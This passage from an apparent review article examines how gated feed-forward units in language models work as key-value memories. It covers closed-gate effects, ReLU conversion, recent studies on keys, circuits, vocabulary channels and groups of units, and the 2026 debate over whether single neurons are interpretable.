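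Between 62% and 83% of gate values in these models were negative. Dam and Gopalakrishnan call a unit "strengthening" if its value vector points even slightly toward its up vector, a much looser condition than the 0.5 cutoff for enrichment. Between 53% and 91% of units in the middle layers were strengthening. A strengthening unit with a closed gate subtracts a little of what its up vector reads, as in the last two rows of the toy example.

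Thousands of such units do this on every token, and their effects add up instead of canceling. On average, a feed-forward layer reduced the residual stream's component along a given direction by 15% to 46%. The effect varied widely, and the component grew for a fifth to a third of directions.

This changes the interpretation of an earlier finding. Patrawala and colleagues had shown that neighboring layers partly cancel each other's contributions, and suggested that each layer proposes features and the next one rejects the unsuitable ones. Dam and Gopalakrishnan compared how strongly a layer shrank the previous layer's contribution with how strongly it shrank that layer's contribution at a different token, which it had no reason to reject. It shrank the contribution from the other token slightly more in all ten models. Closed strengthening units accounted for 71% to 140% of the shrinkage of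 the previous layer's contribution. (The figure can exceed 100% because open strengthening units push the other way.)

For the memory reading, this means that part of what a gated layer writes is not the content of any slot. A general reduction of whatever is in the residual stream does not depend on the input matching a stored pattern, so a complete list of the patterns that open each gate would omit it.

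### Why conversion can still be cheap

ReLU conversion removes every leak but raised the loss by less than 1% in the best-controlled experiment, which seems odd if closed gates matter this much. Retraining explains part of this. Kong and colleagues' clamp turns SiLU into R-S+, the function that Lomeli, Groudiev and colleagues used for model casting and that Dam and Gopalakrishnan also used, so we can compare the same change with different amounts of training afterward.

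| Experiment | Units changed | Further training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kong and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | 2% | none | loss up by about 0.69 (perplexity doubled) |
| Dam and Gopalakrishnan, ten models | all | none | loss of 3.9 to 13.3, models unusable |
| Dam and Gopalakrishnan, Llama 3.2 1B | all | 249 million tokens | loss up by 0.341 |
| Dam and Gopalakrishnan, Qwen2.5-0.5B | all | 249 million tokens | loss up by 0.165 |
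| Lomeli, Groudiev and colleagues, 0.81B model | all | billions of tokens | loss up by 0.008 |

The rows are only roughly comparable because the models and test texts differ, but the differences in their results are large. Removing the leaks without retraining severely damages the models. Dam and Gopalakrishnan removed the leaks gradually from Qwen2.5-0.5B over a short period of training, after which its loss was about 6% higher than a control model's. The gap was still narrowing when training stopped. In the model that Lomeli, Groudiev and colleagues converted, the gap almost disappeared after much longer training.

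The findings do not conflict. Kong and colleagues showed that trained SiLU models rely on leaks, while the conversion experiments showed that a model can learn to do without them. Models that use ReLU from the start must learn grammar without leaks. Dam and Gopalakrishnan also trained small 51.5-million-parameter models with and without leaks and found no clear difference in loss (3.441 with, 3.439 without). They note that with two runs of each kind, they could not detect a difference below about 0.01, roughly the gap between ReGLU and SwiGLU in Shazeer's tests.

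A small average increase in loss also does not rule out serious harm to a few kinds of token. If the whole 0.008 increase fell on 1% of tokens, the loss on those tokens would rise by 0.8, which would cut the probability of the correct token by more than half. Running BLiMP and TSE on a converted model, and on a control with the same additional training, would show whether grammar recovers along with everything else.

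Converting a model to ReLU can remove a readable function from a single unit even if the model as a whole recovers. A ReLU gate would set all the "once again" coefficients of unit 31.9634 to zero, leaving the "meanwhile" cases as its only clear pattern. Another unit might learn to boost "again" during retraining, but a label based on the converted unit would not describe everything the original unit does.

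None of this tests large negative coefficients, because R-S+ and ReLU gates both preserve them. Turbo Sparse's dReLU function removes them, and that model recovered most of its benchmark performance, but only after retraining. To find out what negative coefficients do in an ordinary SwiGLU model, researchers would have to remove them from open gates without retraining, choosing which sign to remove for each unit separately.

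## Testing gated units as memory slots (2025 to 2026)

Gating removed much of what made ReLU layers look like memories. Researchers still describe feed-forward layers that way, and since 2025 they have tested the description on gated models. They agree that a unit's value vector is the stored content but disagree about which of its other two vectors is the key.

### Which vector is the key?

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Training-free Truthfulness Detection via Sparse MLP Value Vectors*, treat the whole coefficient as the strength of the match, so they don't have to choose a single vector as the key. (Other researchers named Liu developed TEAL and LaRoSA.) An unusually low coefficient can be as informative as an unusually high one, and this version does not require most units to be inactive.

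*MemoryLLM* (Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues, 2026) treats the up vector as the key and the gate as a learned weight that amplifies or suppresses the match. In its ideal case, one key supplies the whole output for a token, while in its worst case all keys contribute equally. This interpretation fits best when up values are positive, because a token that points away from the key has a negative up value, which can affect the output as much as a match does.

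In *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) make the opposite choice of notation. Their key is the gate vector, whose dot product goes through SiLU, and the up vector does the reweighting.

The table shows how one unit's response to three tokens looks under each choice.

| Token | Gate value | Up value | Coefficient | With the gate vector as key | With the up vector as key |
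|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0.5 | 1.96 | strong match | weak match |
| B | 0.5 | 4 | 1.24 | weak match | strong match |
| C | 3 | −3 | −8.57 | strong match | strong mismatch |

The layer's output is the same whatever we call the vectors, so no experiment on the output can show which label is right. The choice of label matters when deciding which texts to read, because sorting by gate value puts token A first, sorting by up value puts token B first, and sorting by coefficient size puts token C first.

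### Units that pick out the true answer

Liu and colleagues looked for units whose coefficients distinguish true statements from false ones. They gave a model a multiple-choice question followed by each candidate answer in turn and recorded every unit's coefficient on the last token. If a unit's coefficients for four answers are 0.4, 1.1, −0.2 and 0.3, it votes for the second answer under the "argmax" rule and the third under the "argmin" rule. Their method, TruthV, uses 30 labeled questions to find the most accurate 0.1% of units, then takes a majority vote among them.

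In Gemma 2 2B, that is about 240 of 240,000 units. Across ten sets of questions, their votes were right 70.3% of the time, compared with 49.3% for choosing the answer to which the model assigned the highest probability and 61.7% for an earlier method based on attention.

The argmin rule also reached 70.3%. We should expect this tie because flipping the signs of a unit's up and value vectors turns an argmax unit into an argmin unit without changing the model. The tie therefore does not show that a unit's two sides store different things.

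In the paper's title, "sparse" means that few units are good predictors, not that few units fire. Within one question, a good predictor's coefficient tends to be higher for the true answer, but its usual range shifts from question to question. When Liu and colleagues pooled the questions, the coefficients for true and false answers overlapped so much that no cutoff separated them. These units therefore don't behave like slots for a pattern, which should have large coefficients when the pattern is present and small ones when it is absent.

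For the best unit on each set of questions, the ten tokens that the value vector ranks highest had no visible connection to truth. If the unit's coefficients are negative, however, it promotes the tokens ranked lowest. The units were also partly specific to the questions used to choose them. Units chosen on a set of dialogue questions scored 55.3% on a set of science questions, compared with 74.7% for units chosen on the science questions. TruthV uses only the units' coefficients, so it can't show that the model uses these units to judge what is true.

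### A feed-forward layer as a lookup table

Jaiswal and colleagues trained models, called MemoryLLM, whose feed-forward layers act as memories by design. In an ordinary transformer, a feed-forward layer reads the residual stream, which contains information from earlier words. In MemoryLLM, every feed-forward layer reads only the token's embedding, the fixed vector that represents it before any layer has run. The word "bank" therefore gets the same output from a given feed-forward layer in every sentence. Each layer is equivalent to a table with one row for each of the 128,256 tokens in the vocabulary. A developer can compute this table in advance and keep it in ordinary storage.

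In the first layer of a model with about a billion parameters, tokens with similar coefficients formed recognizable clusters, such as punctuation marks, personal names and places. Jaiswal and colleagues take this as evidence that similar tokens use similar keys. This evidence is weak, because similar tokens start with similar embeddings, and even a layer with random weights would tend to give them similar coefficients. Clustering the embeddings would be a useful control.

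Jaiswal and colleagues also scaled down the output of all the feed-forward layers. Halving it cut accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, from 36% to 11%, but cut accuracy on WinoGrande only from 52% to 50%. They conclude that the layers matter more for recalling information than for reasoning. But WinoGrande questions have two choices, so the model's accuracy was already close to the 50% expected from guessing and had little room to fall.

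MemoryLLM's design makes its predictions worse. After 50 billion training tokens, a version with 737 million parameters had a perplexity of 22.1 on web text, compared with 19.7 for an ordinary model of the same size. Moving three-eighths of the feed-forward parameters into a part that reads the residual stream closed much of the gap. The comparison suggests that ordinary feed-forward layers do useful work that a table of tokens can't, so the clusters in MemoryLLM are not evidence about the keys of an ordinary SwiGLU model.

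### Units against learned features

Many researchers stopped trying to interpret single units because one unit often responds to several unrelated things. They turned to sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to reconstruct a model's activations from a few features in a large learned set. Transcoders also use a few features at a time, but they learn to predict a feed-forward layer's output from its input. Both have the form of a key-value memory, in which each feature has one vector that detects it and another that it adds to the output. Ye and colleagues asked whether these learned features are easier to interpret than the model's own units.

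They tested the units in three forms. The plain version uses every coefficient. The top-k version keeps the k largest in each layer for each token, with k = 10 in the main experiments, and zeroes the rest. The normalized version multiplies each coefficient by the length of its value vector, as in *ReLU² Wins*. Normalizing made almost no difference. Their equation normalizes before selecting the top 10, but they describe the code as normalizing afterward, which would not affect which 10 units are selected.

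Like the top-p rule, the top-k version ranks coefficients by absolute value, so it keeps strong negative ones. But when Ye and colleagues collected texts to show what a unit responds to, they counted only positive coefficients. The "when" unit in OLMo-7B, whose strongest responses are negative, would have been judged by texts that produce its weaker, positive responses. Autoencoder features are never negative, so this choice does not affect them, and the comparison may understate how readable the units are.

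Three of the five models in the study were gated: Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The scores come from SAEBench, a set of tests for sparse autoencoders. These are the results for a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, with a randomly initialized model as a baseline.

| Measure | Sparse autoencoder | Transcoder | All units | Top 10 units | Random model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variation in the output reproduced | 0.699 | 0.637 | 1.000 | 0.160 | 1.000 |
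| Accuracy of simple classifiers using a few features | 0.846 | 0.854 | 0.827 | 0.768 | 0.798 |
| Predicting activity from a description | 0.782 | 0.790 | 0.710 | 0.772 | 0.679 |
| Splitting one concept over many features (lower is better) | 0.087 | 0.025 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| Removing a misleading cue | 0.170 | 0.104 | 0.041 | 0.045 | 0.004 |

The classifier test provides little evidence about learned memories, because the random model scored higher than the top 10 units of the trained one. The description test is more informative. A language model describes a feature from texts that activate it, then uses the description to guess which of 14 new texts activate it. Only two of them do, so answering "no" every time would score 0.857, and the scores are useful only for comparing methods. The plain units in Gemma scored closer to the random model than to the autoencoder. In Llama 3.1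 8B they scored 0.751, slightly closer to the autoencoder (0.817) than to the random model (0.656).

Keeping only the top 10 units raised the description score almost to the autoencoder's level. This makes sense if a unit's strong responses have more in common than its weak ones. But those 10 units reproduced only 16% of the variation in the layer's output, while the autoencoder reproduced 70% with about 100 active features.

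In the test in the last row of the table, a classifier learns to rely on a misleading cue, such as gender when the task is to identify a profession, and the researchers then delete the 20 features most connected with the cue. The autoencoder did four times as well as the units in both main models, but Ye and colleagues warn that this score changes greatly with the number of deleted features. In another test, the researchers tried to change one fact about a thing, such as which continent Japan is in, without changing other facts about it. No method made the intended change reliably, and all scored 0.012 or lower in both models.

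One of the researchers also rated 50 features from each method, without knowing which method each came from, using the ten texts that activated each feature most.

| Source | Surface pattern | Concept | No clear pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| All units | 6 | 8 | 36 |
| Top 10 units | 9 | 9 | 32 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 6 | 9 | 35 |
| Transcoder | 16 | 11 | 23 |

By this measure, around 70% of both units and autoencoder features are uninterpretable. With only 50 features per method, the test could easily miss a difference of 10 percentage points. Geva and colleagues had earlier found a pattern for every unit they examined, but they used a looser standard, so we can't attribute the difference between their result and this one to gating.

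Most of the transcoder's features were not copies of the units. Ye and colleagues compared the output directions of the two and found that 41% of units and 66% of transcoder features had no counterpart with a cosine of at least 0.3. They suggest that the transcoder may have split the units into simpler parts or learned features that the model does not use. Some features may also have gone unmatched because the search looked only for the most positive cosine, which would miss a feature that matched the negative side of a unit, −v.

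### Circuits of a few hundred units

Describing a unit does little to show whether the model depends on it. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested dependence directly in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* by looking for circuits, small sets of units that are enough to produce a particular behavior.

Earlier comparisons found that circuits needed far fewer autoencoder features than neurons, but they counted the entries of the layer's output vector as neurons, rather than the units' coefficients. Each output entry is a sum over all the units in the layer (14,336 in Llama 3.1 8B). The activation function works on each unit separately, which favors separate roles for units during training but does not similarly favor separate roles for output entries. When Arora and colleagues used coefficients instead, circuits became about 100 times smaller.

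Their main task was subject-verb agreement. Llama should score "have" higher than "has" after "The secretaries near the cars", and the reverse after "The secretary near the cars". To find the units responsible, they used RelP, which treats several parts of the model as constants for each input, including the factor σ(z) in SiLU. A single backward pass then estimates how much each unit contributed to the difference between the two scores.

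The usual calculation needs a correction for gated units. With σ held constant, the coefficient is a product of two dot products, so the calculation attributes the full coefficient to both the gate value and the up value. If both values are 3, the coefficient is 8.57 and is counted twice. RelP halves each amount to 4.29, which makes the total correct. But the even split is a rule of the method, so it isn't evidence of which vector is the key.

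To check a circuit, Arora and colleagues left its units alone and set every other unit to its average coefficient over the dataset. Faithfulness is the share of the model's preference for the right verb that survives:

faithfulness = (preference with the circuit − preference with all units averaged) / (preference of the full model − preference with all units averaged)

If "have" leads by 4 points in the full model, 0 in the fully averaged model and 3.8 in the circuit, faithfulness is 0.95. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 units gave nearly perfect faithfulness, and averaging out those units instead of the rest removed nearly all of the lead. Circuits built from autoencoder features were about the same size. The same held in two Gemma 2 models.

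Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 units, so 200 is fewer than one in 2,000. Szatkowski and colleagues found that the same model needs about 6,900 active units in each layer, or some 220,000 in all, to keep 99% of its accuracy. The circuit count is much lower because it measures how few units make a difference to one choice. A unit whose coefficient is 5 on every sentence in the dataset would be left out of the circuit, because replacing the coefficient with its average changes nothing. A unit with a coefficient of 1 for plural subjects and −1 for singular ones would belong in the circuit, although it fires much less strongly. Coefficients were also the sparsest choice when the researchers set the excluded units to zero instead of to their averages, but the task still covers only singular and plural.

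Arora and colleagues handled signs more carefully than most. They wrote one description for each unit's positive coefficients and another for its negative ones, and accounted for the possibility that a negative coefficient can support the right answer. In a second experiment, they traced how Llama answers a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found 257 important units and picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions, which they sorted into groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Of these 23 units, 13 contributed through negative coefficients, so a search of positive coefficients alone would have missed their relevant side.

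Strengthening, weakening or reversing a group changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. One unit in the "say a capital" group had a consistent effect across 50 similar questions, and changing its strength could switch the answer from the capital to the state in most of them. This is strong evidence that a single gated unit can have a specific function. It is less clear how typical such units are, because the researchers chose the 23 units in the diagram partly for their readable descriptions and left out the other 234.

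The descriptions also suggest that a unit's positive and negative activations can correspond to related but different patterns. One unit in the agreement circuit activates positively on the English pronoun "it" and negatively on various Russian nouns and pronouns. Both patterns involve grammatical number, but they are not opposites.

### Several keys and one value

Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, went further and split the vectors of a single unit into parts. Their method, ROTATE, uses only the weights and needs no text. Like the method of Geva and colleagues, it uses the output embedding to turn a vector into token scores. It then looks for nearby directions whose scores stand out on only a few tokens.

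The measure of standing out is kurtosis, the average fourth power of the scores' distances from their mean, divided by the square of their variance. Suppose there are ten tokens. If five score 3 and five score −3, the kurtosis is 1. If one scores 9 and the other nine score −1, the variance is the same but the kurtosis is 8.1. From a weight vector w, ROTATE searches for a direction v that minimizes

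−λ log(1 + kurtosis of v's token scores) + 1 − cos(v, w)

The first term rewards concentration on a few tokens and the second keeps v close to w. The program then hides the tokens that stood out and searches again, 50 times for each vector. Avrahamy and colleagues call the results vocabulary channels.

The first test of the gate vectors' channels used a language model to describe each channel and write 40 texts that fit the description and 40 that did not. A channel passed if the unit responded significantly more to the texts that fit. The second test used a language model to choose the right channel's description from five options, given texts that strongly activated the unit. A comparison method split the vectors with features from existing sparse autoencoders.

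| Test | Method | Llama 3.1 8B, layer 18 | Llama 3.1 8B, layer 22 | Gemma 2 2B, layer 4 | Gemma 2 2B, layer 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channels that passed | ROTATE | 71% | 58% | 46% | 47% |
| | Best autoencoder version | 49% | 46% | 34% | 37% |
| | Random | 25% | 20% | 17% | 24% |
| Texts matched to the right description | ROTATE | 55% | 49% | 55% | 60% |
| | Best autoencoder version | 44% | 41% | 42% | 49% |
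| | Random | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

Deleting one channel from a gate vector drove the unit's response toward zero on the texts assigned to that channel and left its response to other texts nearly unchanged. The drop is partly expected because the method assigns each text to the channel it matches best, so deleting that channel removes much of the match. The nearly unchanged response to other texts is better evidence that the unit responds to several separate patterns.

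ROTATE produces 50 channels because the researchers set it to run 50 times, and in Gemma more than half of those channels failed the first test, so the number of channels is not a count of memories.

Value vectors also split into channels. When Avrahamy and colleagues deleted one channel and had the model put the remaining vector into words, tokens from the deleted channel became 87% to 90% less frequent. But a unit has only one coefficient per token, so when it fires it writes all of its output channels at once. If its gate vector responds to both cooking and law, and its value vector promotes both "oven" and "court", a recipe will make the unit promote "court" as well as "oven". Such a unit has several keys that share one mixed value, and other units have to remove the unwanted part.

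Avrahamy and colleagues also took sign into account, describing a unit's positive and negative activations separately and using the channels of its up vector to tell the two apart. In comparisons on Llama, a judging model chose descriptions from their method, ROTATE, more often than those from an established method based on the texts that activate each unit most strongly. The advantage was largest for texts ranked 100th to 500th by activation, where ROTATE won 63% to 69% of comparisons. Examining only the top 25 texts, as Geva and colleagues did, can evidently miss patterns that appear a little further down the ranking.

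### Memories spread over groups of units

Two gated units can store two clean associations even if neither unit holds one by itself. Let a and b be perpendicular input patterns of length 1, and let p and q be the outputs they should produce. Suppose both gates output 1.

| Unit | Up vector | Value vector | Coefficient for a | Coefficient for b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a + b | p + q | 1 | 1 |
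| 2 | a − b | p − q | 1 | −1 |

For input a, the layer writes (p + q) + (p − q) = 2p. For input b, it writes (p + q) − (p − q) = 2q. Unit 1, viewed alone, responds to two patterns and promotes two outputs. The negative coefficient is essential because setting it to zero would leave p + q for input b. The example shows why a mixed unit can be part of an orderly memory, though it doesn't establish whether trained models store much this way.

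Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features via Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, looked for such groups. They put the coefficients for many tokens into a table A, with one row per unit and one column per token, and approximated it by a product of two smaller tables:

A ≈ ZY

Each column of Z describes a group by giving every unit a weight, which can be negative. The method keeps the weights with the largest absolute values and sets the rest to zero. Each column of Y gives the strength of each group on one token, which can't be negative. For example, if a group gives weights of 2 and −1 to two units and is present at strength 3, it accounts for coefficients of 6 and −3. A group can therefore make a unit subtract, but the group's own strength is never negative, so the group replaces the unit as the non-negative memory slot.

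With 100 groups per layer in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B, more than three-quarters of the groups responded more to texts written to fit their description than to neutral texts, a rate comparable to that of existing autoencoders. When Shafran and colleagues steered the model toward a concept, the groups worked better than the autoencoders and often better than a method that had labeled examples of the concept. Each feature's score was its best over seven strengths and both directions, so it measures a group's effect after tuning rather than at its usual strength.

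The days of the week are the clearest example of how groups share units. Strengthening a core set of units raised the scores of all seven days by 4.7 to 6.0. Strengthening the units specific to Wednesday raised "Wednesday" by 2.5 and lowered every other day by 2.7 to 4.3. No single unit had to store "Wednesday", because some units favored days in general and others narrowed the choice to a particular day.

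That experiment used GPT-2 Large, which has ungated GELU layers, so this kind of sharing also occurs without gating. Shafran and colleagues limited their method to a few hundred groups per layer, far fewer than the number of units. With so few groups, the method is bound to pick up broad patterns more readily than narrow ones, and it could miss a unit that stores a single rare fact by itself.

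## The dispute over reading single units (October to November 2026)

Splitting a unit's vectors and looking for groups of units are both responses to the worry that single units are too tangled to read. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this worry rests on misread evidence. Cammarata works at Goodfire, a company that studies how AI models work internally, and had earlier helped to establish the view he now rejects. His colleagues followed with measurements in November, and two researchers at Anthropic published related findings. A count of active units in 23 models provided evidence against his position, and several well-known researchers were unconvinced.

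Much of the dispute is about definitions. A unit can look readable or unreadable depending on whether the reader counts its weak activations. The number of units a model needs can be a small share of the total and still be in the hundreds of thousands.

### Two poles per unit

The usual explanation for tangled units is superposition, the hypothesis that a network with more concepts than units stores unrelated concepts in the same unit because they rarely interfere. Its most famous example was a unit in InceptionV1, an early image classifier, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks the unit detects a V shape. Gao (2026), in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告*, a report for the Chinese technology site Leiphone, writes that pointed fox faces, flames and the V-shaped jets of a fireboat also raise the unit's activation, while round faces, balls and wheels lower it.

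Cammarata calls the two ends of a unit's range its poles and interprets each one separately. In a gated layer, the positive pole consists of the unit's positive coefficients and the negative pole of its negative ones. These are the two slots created by splitting a coefficient into m⁺ and m⁻.

The V-shape example only partly applies to SwiGLU models. InceptionV1 uses ReLU, so the unit outputs exactly zero for both wheels and balls, and later layers can't use it to distinguish them. The negative pole in that model only helps a researcher see what the unit measures. In a SwiGLU model, the negative pole writes to the residual stream and can have a function of its own.

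Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often alongside smaller related ones. About 7% have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%.

Those are percentages of poles, not of units. If the two poles of a unit were independent, 81% of units (0.9 × 0.9) would have one main job at each pole, 18% at only one pole and 1% at neither. A unit with two readable poles may also have two different jobs, and the 90% estimate would hold even if most units did. V shapes and round shapes are opposite ends of one measurement, but the unit that Arora and colleagues found in Llama has the English "it" at one pole and Russian nouns and pronouns at the other. That unit could count as two clean poles without being one clean unit.

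It is also far above earlier figures. An automated project that Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023 found about 1.7% of units interpretable by its most generous measure. More recently, the rater in the study by Ye and colleagues saw no clear pattern in 36 of 50 units. Different standards of proof must explain some of the gap. That rater read ten texts per unit and saw only those with positive coefficients, while Cammarata studies both poles and uses AI agents to run experiments on a unit's connections. A more persistent investigator will find more real patterns and probably more accidental ones.

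### What counts as one job

Cammarata's alternative to superposition is a process he calls recursive generalization. During training, a unit that detects one pattern begins to detect related patterns, and then patterns related to those. One unit started by detecting "iy", then extended to "diy" and later to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last patterns would call them unrelated.

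Under superposition, the fact that two concepts share a unit means very little, because the network could have packed its concepts in many other ways that worked almost as well. But under recursive generalization, each pattern is related to the one it grew from, and a researcher can look for the connection.

Cammarata tested this on image models by training versions of an improved InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes. In the smaller versions, units covered broader concepts, such as one unit for many kinds of car, instead of taking on unrelated ones. Gao describes a harsher test, in which he cut one layer of the original network from 480 units to 10 and retrained from scratch. All ten were readable. One responded to curves and rings in general, replacing ten separate detectors for curves at different angles.

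That is good evidence that a shortage of units doesn't have to produce arbitrary mixtures, but it is weaker evidence about language models. Curves at ten angles belong to an obvious broader category, whereas a language model has to store a great many separate facts, such as the birthplaces of two minor politicians, that don't combine into anything useful.

Having one job is also a looser standard for a unit than storing one memory. "Diy" and "do it yourself" could share a value because the same continuations suit both, but it is much harder to predict what follows "iy" alone. A unit that covers all three has a coherent history and may merit a single label, but it is closer to several keys sharing one value, the arrangement Avrahamy and colleagues found in the weights.

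Cammarata concedes that the count depends on how he groups the patterns, for example whether he counts closely related idioms in two languages as one pattern or two. He does not think the grouping matters much, and cares more about why the patterns share a unit. But it matters a good deal for checking the memory reading, because almost any two texts are "related" if the chain of connections between them can be long enough.

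### How far down to count

The estimate also depends on how weak an activation the audit includes. Cammarata describes a unit for the Titanic that activates weakly on sea voyages in general, as well as on steam engines and other technology of the period. A unit for Donald Trump activates weakly on MAGA hats and on people connected with him.

Suppose the Titanic unit's coefficients are around 10 on texts about the ship, 3 on other voyages and 2 on steam engines. The same unit has one job if the audit ignores coefficients below half of the maximum, but one main job and two related ones if it ignores only those below a tenth.

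Cutoffs can also use percentiles, which give different results for rare patterns. In a sample of a million tokens, the top 3% of a unit's values covers 30,000 tokens. If only 300 of those come from passages about the Titanic, then 99% of the "strong" activations come from other text. For a unit that detects a common word, all 30,000 might fit the same pattern. A percentile cutoff can therefore make a unit that detects one rare pattern look unselective. Cammarata is wary of imposing one standard on every unit and prefers to rely on each unit's own range.

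In the small samples he studied more closely, about 97% of poles were free of arbitrary mixtures when he considered only strong activations. He also found that some apparent second functions were artifacts of the analysis tools. For example, the Titanic unit's "unrelated" activations often occurred where the next word was "boat", but a program that examined only the preceding text had missed this. Similarly, the clearest pattern for Gerstner and Schütze's "again" unit was in the next word.

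Weak activations would not matter much if the model could do without them. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested this on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. The experts that the router chooses for a token have 4,096 units between them in each layer, according to a reply by inneratom-ai (2026) in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*. Tigges and colleagues kept the 320 with the strongest activations on each token and set the other 92.2% to zero, which raised the loss by 2.9%.

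They call the effect on the model's capabilities modest, but a 2.9% rise in loss is larger than SwiGLU's advantage over ReLU in Shazeer's tests. For a model with a loss of 2, the rise is 0.058, which makes perplexity about 6% worse. Luo and colleagues had allowed perplexity to worsen by only 1%, which for the same model is a rise in loss of about 0.5%. A stricter limit would have left more than 320 units active.

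Tigges and colleagues also looked at each unit's range over many tokens. Most of a unit's influence on later parts of the model came from values above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd. This result agrees with the zeroing test, but the two analyses rank different things. The example below has two units and four tokens.

| Token | Coefficient of unit A | Coefficient of unit B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 4 |
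| 2 | 9 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 8 | −0.1 |
| 4 | 8 | 0.1 |

Keeping only the stronger unit on each token keeps A every time. Yet B's value of 4 on the first token is forty times its value on the last, and a researcher who studied B alone would call it a strong activation. A unit that stores a rare name could behave like B. Zeroing by token removes units that are weak compared with other units on the same token, while percentiles identify the tokens on which a unit is unusually active compared with its own values on other tokens.

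### Whether the weak values are noise

The 2.9% loss increase is an average over all tokens, so a few abilities could still be seriously harmed. Tigges and colleagues devote a section to restoring reasoning with what they call double-negative activations, so they evidently don't think every weak value can be discarded. The name fits cases where the gate value and the up value are both negative, like the "once again" cases of OLMo-7B's unit 31.9634. A cutoff on size would usually remove these activations.

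Kong and colleagues had already shown that clamping the negative gate values of a few units made Llama and Mistral worse at grammar, so closed gates can matter. Those negative values would look like background in a histogram. So small coefficients are mostly dispensable for average loss, but some carry information that particular abilities depend on.

This limits what a description of strong activations can cover. Tigges and colleagues found that the stronger an activation is, the more the model depends on it and the more precisely a short description fits it. Someone who reads only the strong activations therefore sees the ones that short descriptions fit best. That is reasonable for many purposes, because the model depends most on those activations, but weaker activations can't be assumed to be fainter cases of the same thing.

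### From similar texts to similar circuits

Most earlier studies judged a unit by whether the texts that activate it have something in common. Tigges and colleagues instead traced which earlier units drive it on each text and which later units use its output, then grouped these small circuits into modes. A mode can include texts about different subjects if the same earlier units drive the activation and the same later units use it. If the model uses the activation differently in two texts, they can belong to different modes even when they share a word.

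Most units had one mode, or one that affected the model far more than any other. When a unit had more than one important mode, it had only a few. Tigges and colleagues accept that some units respond to unrelated things, and give the example of a unit for Colorado with a rare second mode for "tornado".

Weighting modes by their effect makes sense for explaining what a model usually does, but it gives little weight to rare modes. If a unit helps with Colorado on 10,000 tokens and with tornadoes on 20, the tornado mode hardly counts. A store of facts would consist largely of such rare modes, each used on a handful of tokens in a large corpus.

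They then used three tests to evaluate descriptions written by AI agents. In the first, a judge model used the description to predict whether a unit would fire in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternatives were random texts. Random alternatives make the test easy, because a description that mentions Colorado separates a passage about Denver from a random one but might not separate the Denver passage from one about Utah.

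The second test, simulation, was harder. A model used the description to estimate the unit's activation on each token, and the researchers measured how well these estimates repaired the damage from removing the unit. The estimates repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired. For example, if removing a unit raised the loss by 0.010 and the best possible simulation could reverse 0.008 of that, a score of 73% would mean reversing about 0.006. This is stronger evidence than a match between texts because the test measures the size of the activations and their effect. The result applies only to the unit's high-activation range.

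In the third test, a model wrote new text from each unit's description, and the units fired more strongly on that text than on anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. The descriptions therefore identified something that drives the units. But text written to excite a unit can combine cues that never occur together in ordinary writing, so the result provides little evidence about the unit's moderate activations.

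These experiments support the memory reading with the best evidence so far that strong activations in a current gated model have a describable cause. They also suggest looking for a unit's role in a circuit, which is a broader category than a stored association. For example, a unit that detects whether a sentence is a question could have a single, clear mode without storing anything.

### A smaller share and a larger number

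In a reply posted on the forum LessWrong, the group inneratom-ai examined whether the figure of 92.2% would hold in other models. They tested 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. Seventeen were dense, meaning that every unit runs on every token, and six were mixtures of experts. The group allowed loss to rise by at most 2.9% and measured how many units each model needed to stay within that limit.

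Larger models needed a smaller share of their units in all four dense families. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the number of units needed per token rose with model size in every family.

| Family | Sizes | Units needed per token, all layers | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
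| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

In Gemma 3, the total number of units grows 36-fold from the smallest model to the largest, while the share needed falls by less than half. Part of the increase comes from the larger models having more layers, since the count includes the units in every layer.

In the 27-billion-parameter Gemma, 21.5% of a layer's 21,504 units is about 4,600. Szatkowski and colleagues found a similar number, 5,570, using a different rule for choosing units and a different measure of harm, so the order of magnitude is probably right.

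The 2.9% budget may exaggerate the increase in counts somewhat, because larger models have lower losses and are therefore allowed a smaller absolute rise. The loss may rise by 0.087 in a model with a loss of 3, but by only 0.058 in one with a loss of 2. A fixed absolute budget would lower the larger models' counts, though probably not by enough to cancel a 20-fold increase.

Whether this count contradicts Goodfire depends on which claim is being compared. Tigges and colleagues call units sparse because removing most of them does the model little harm. The 23-model study found the same tendency, and larger models could lose a larger fraction of their units. The study did not examine what any unit responds to, so it does not test the 90% estimate. The group planned a separate labeling study to do that. Their title is broader than their evidence supports, much as Cammarata's was.

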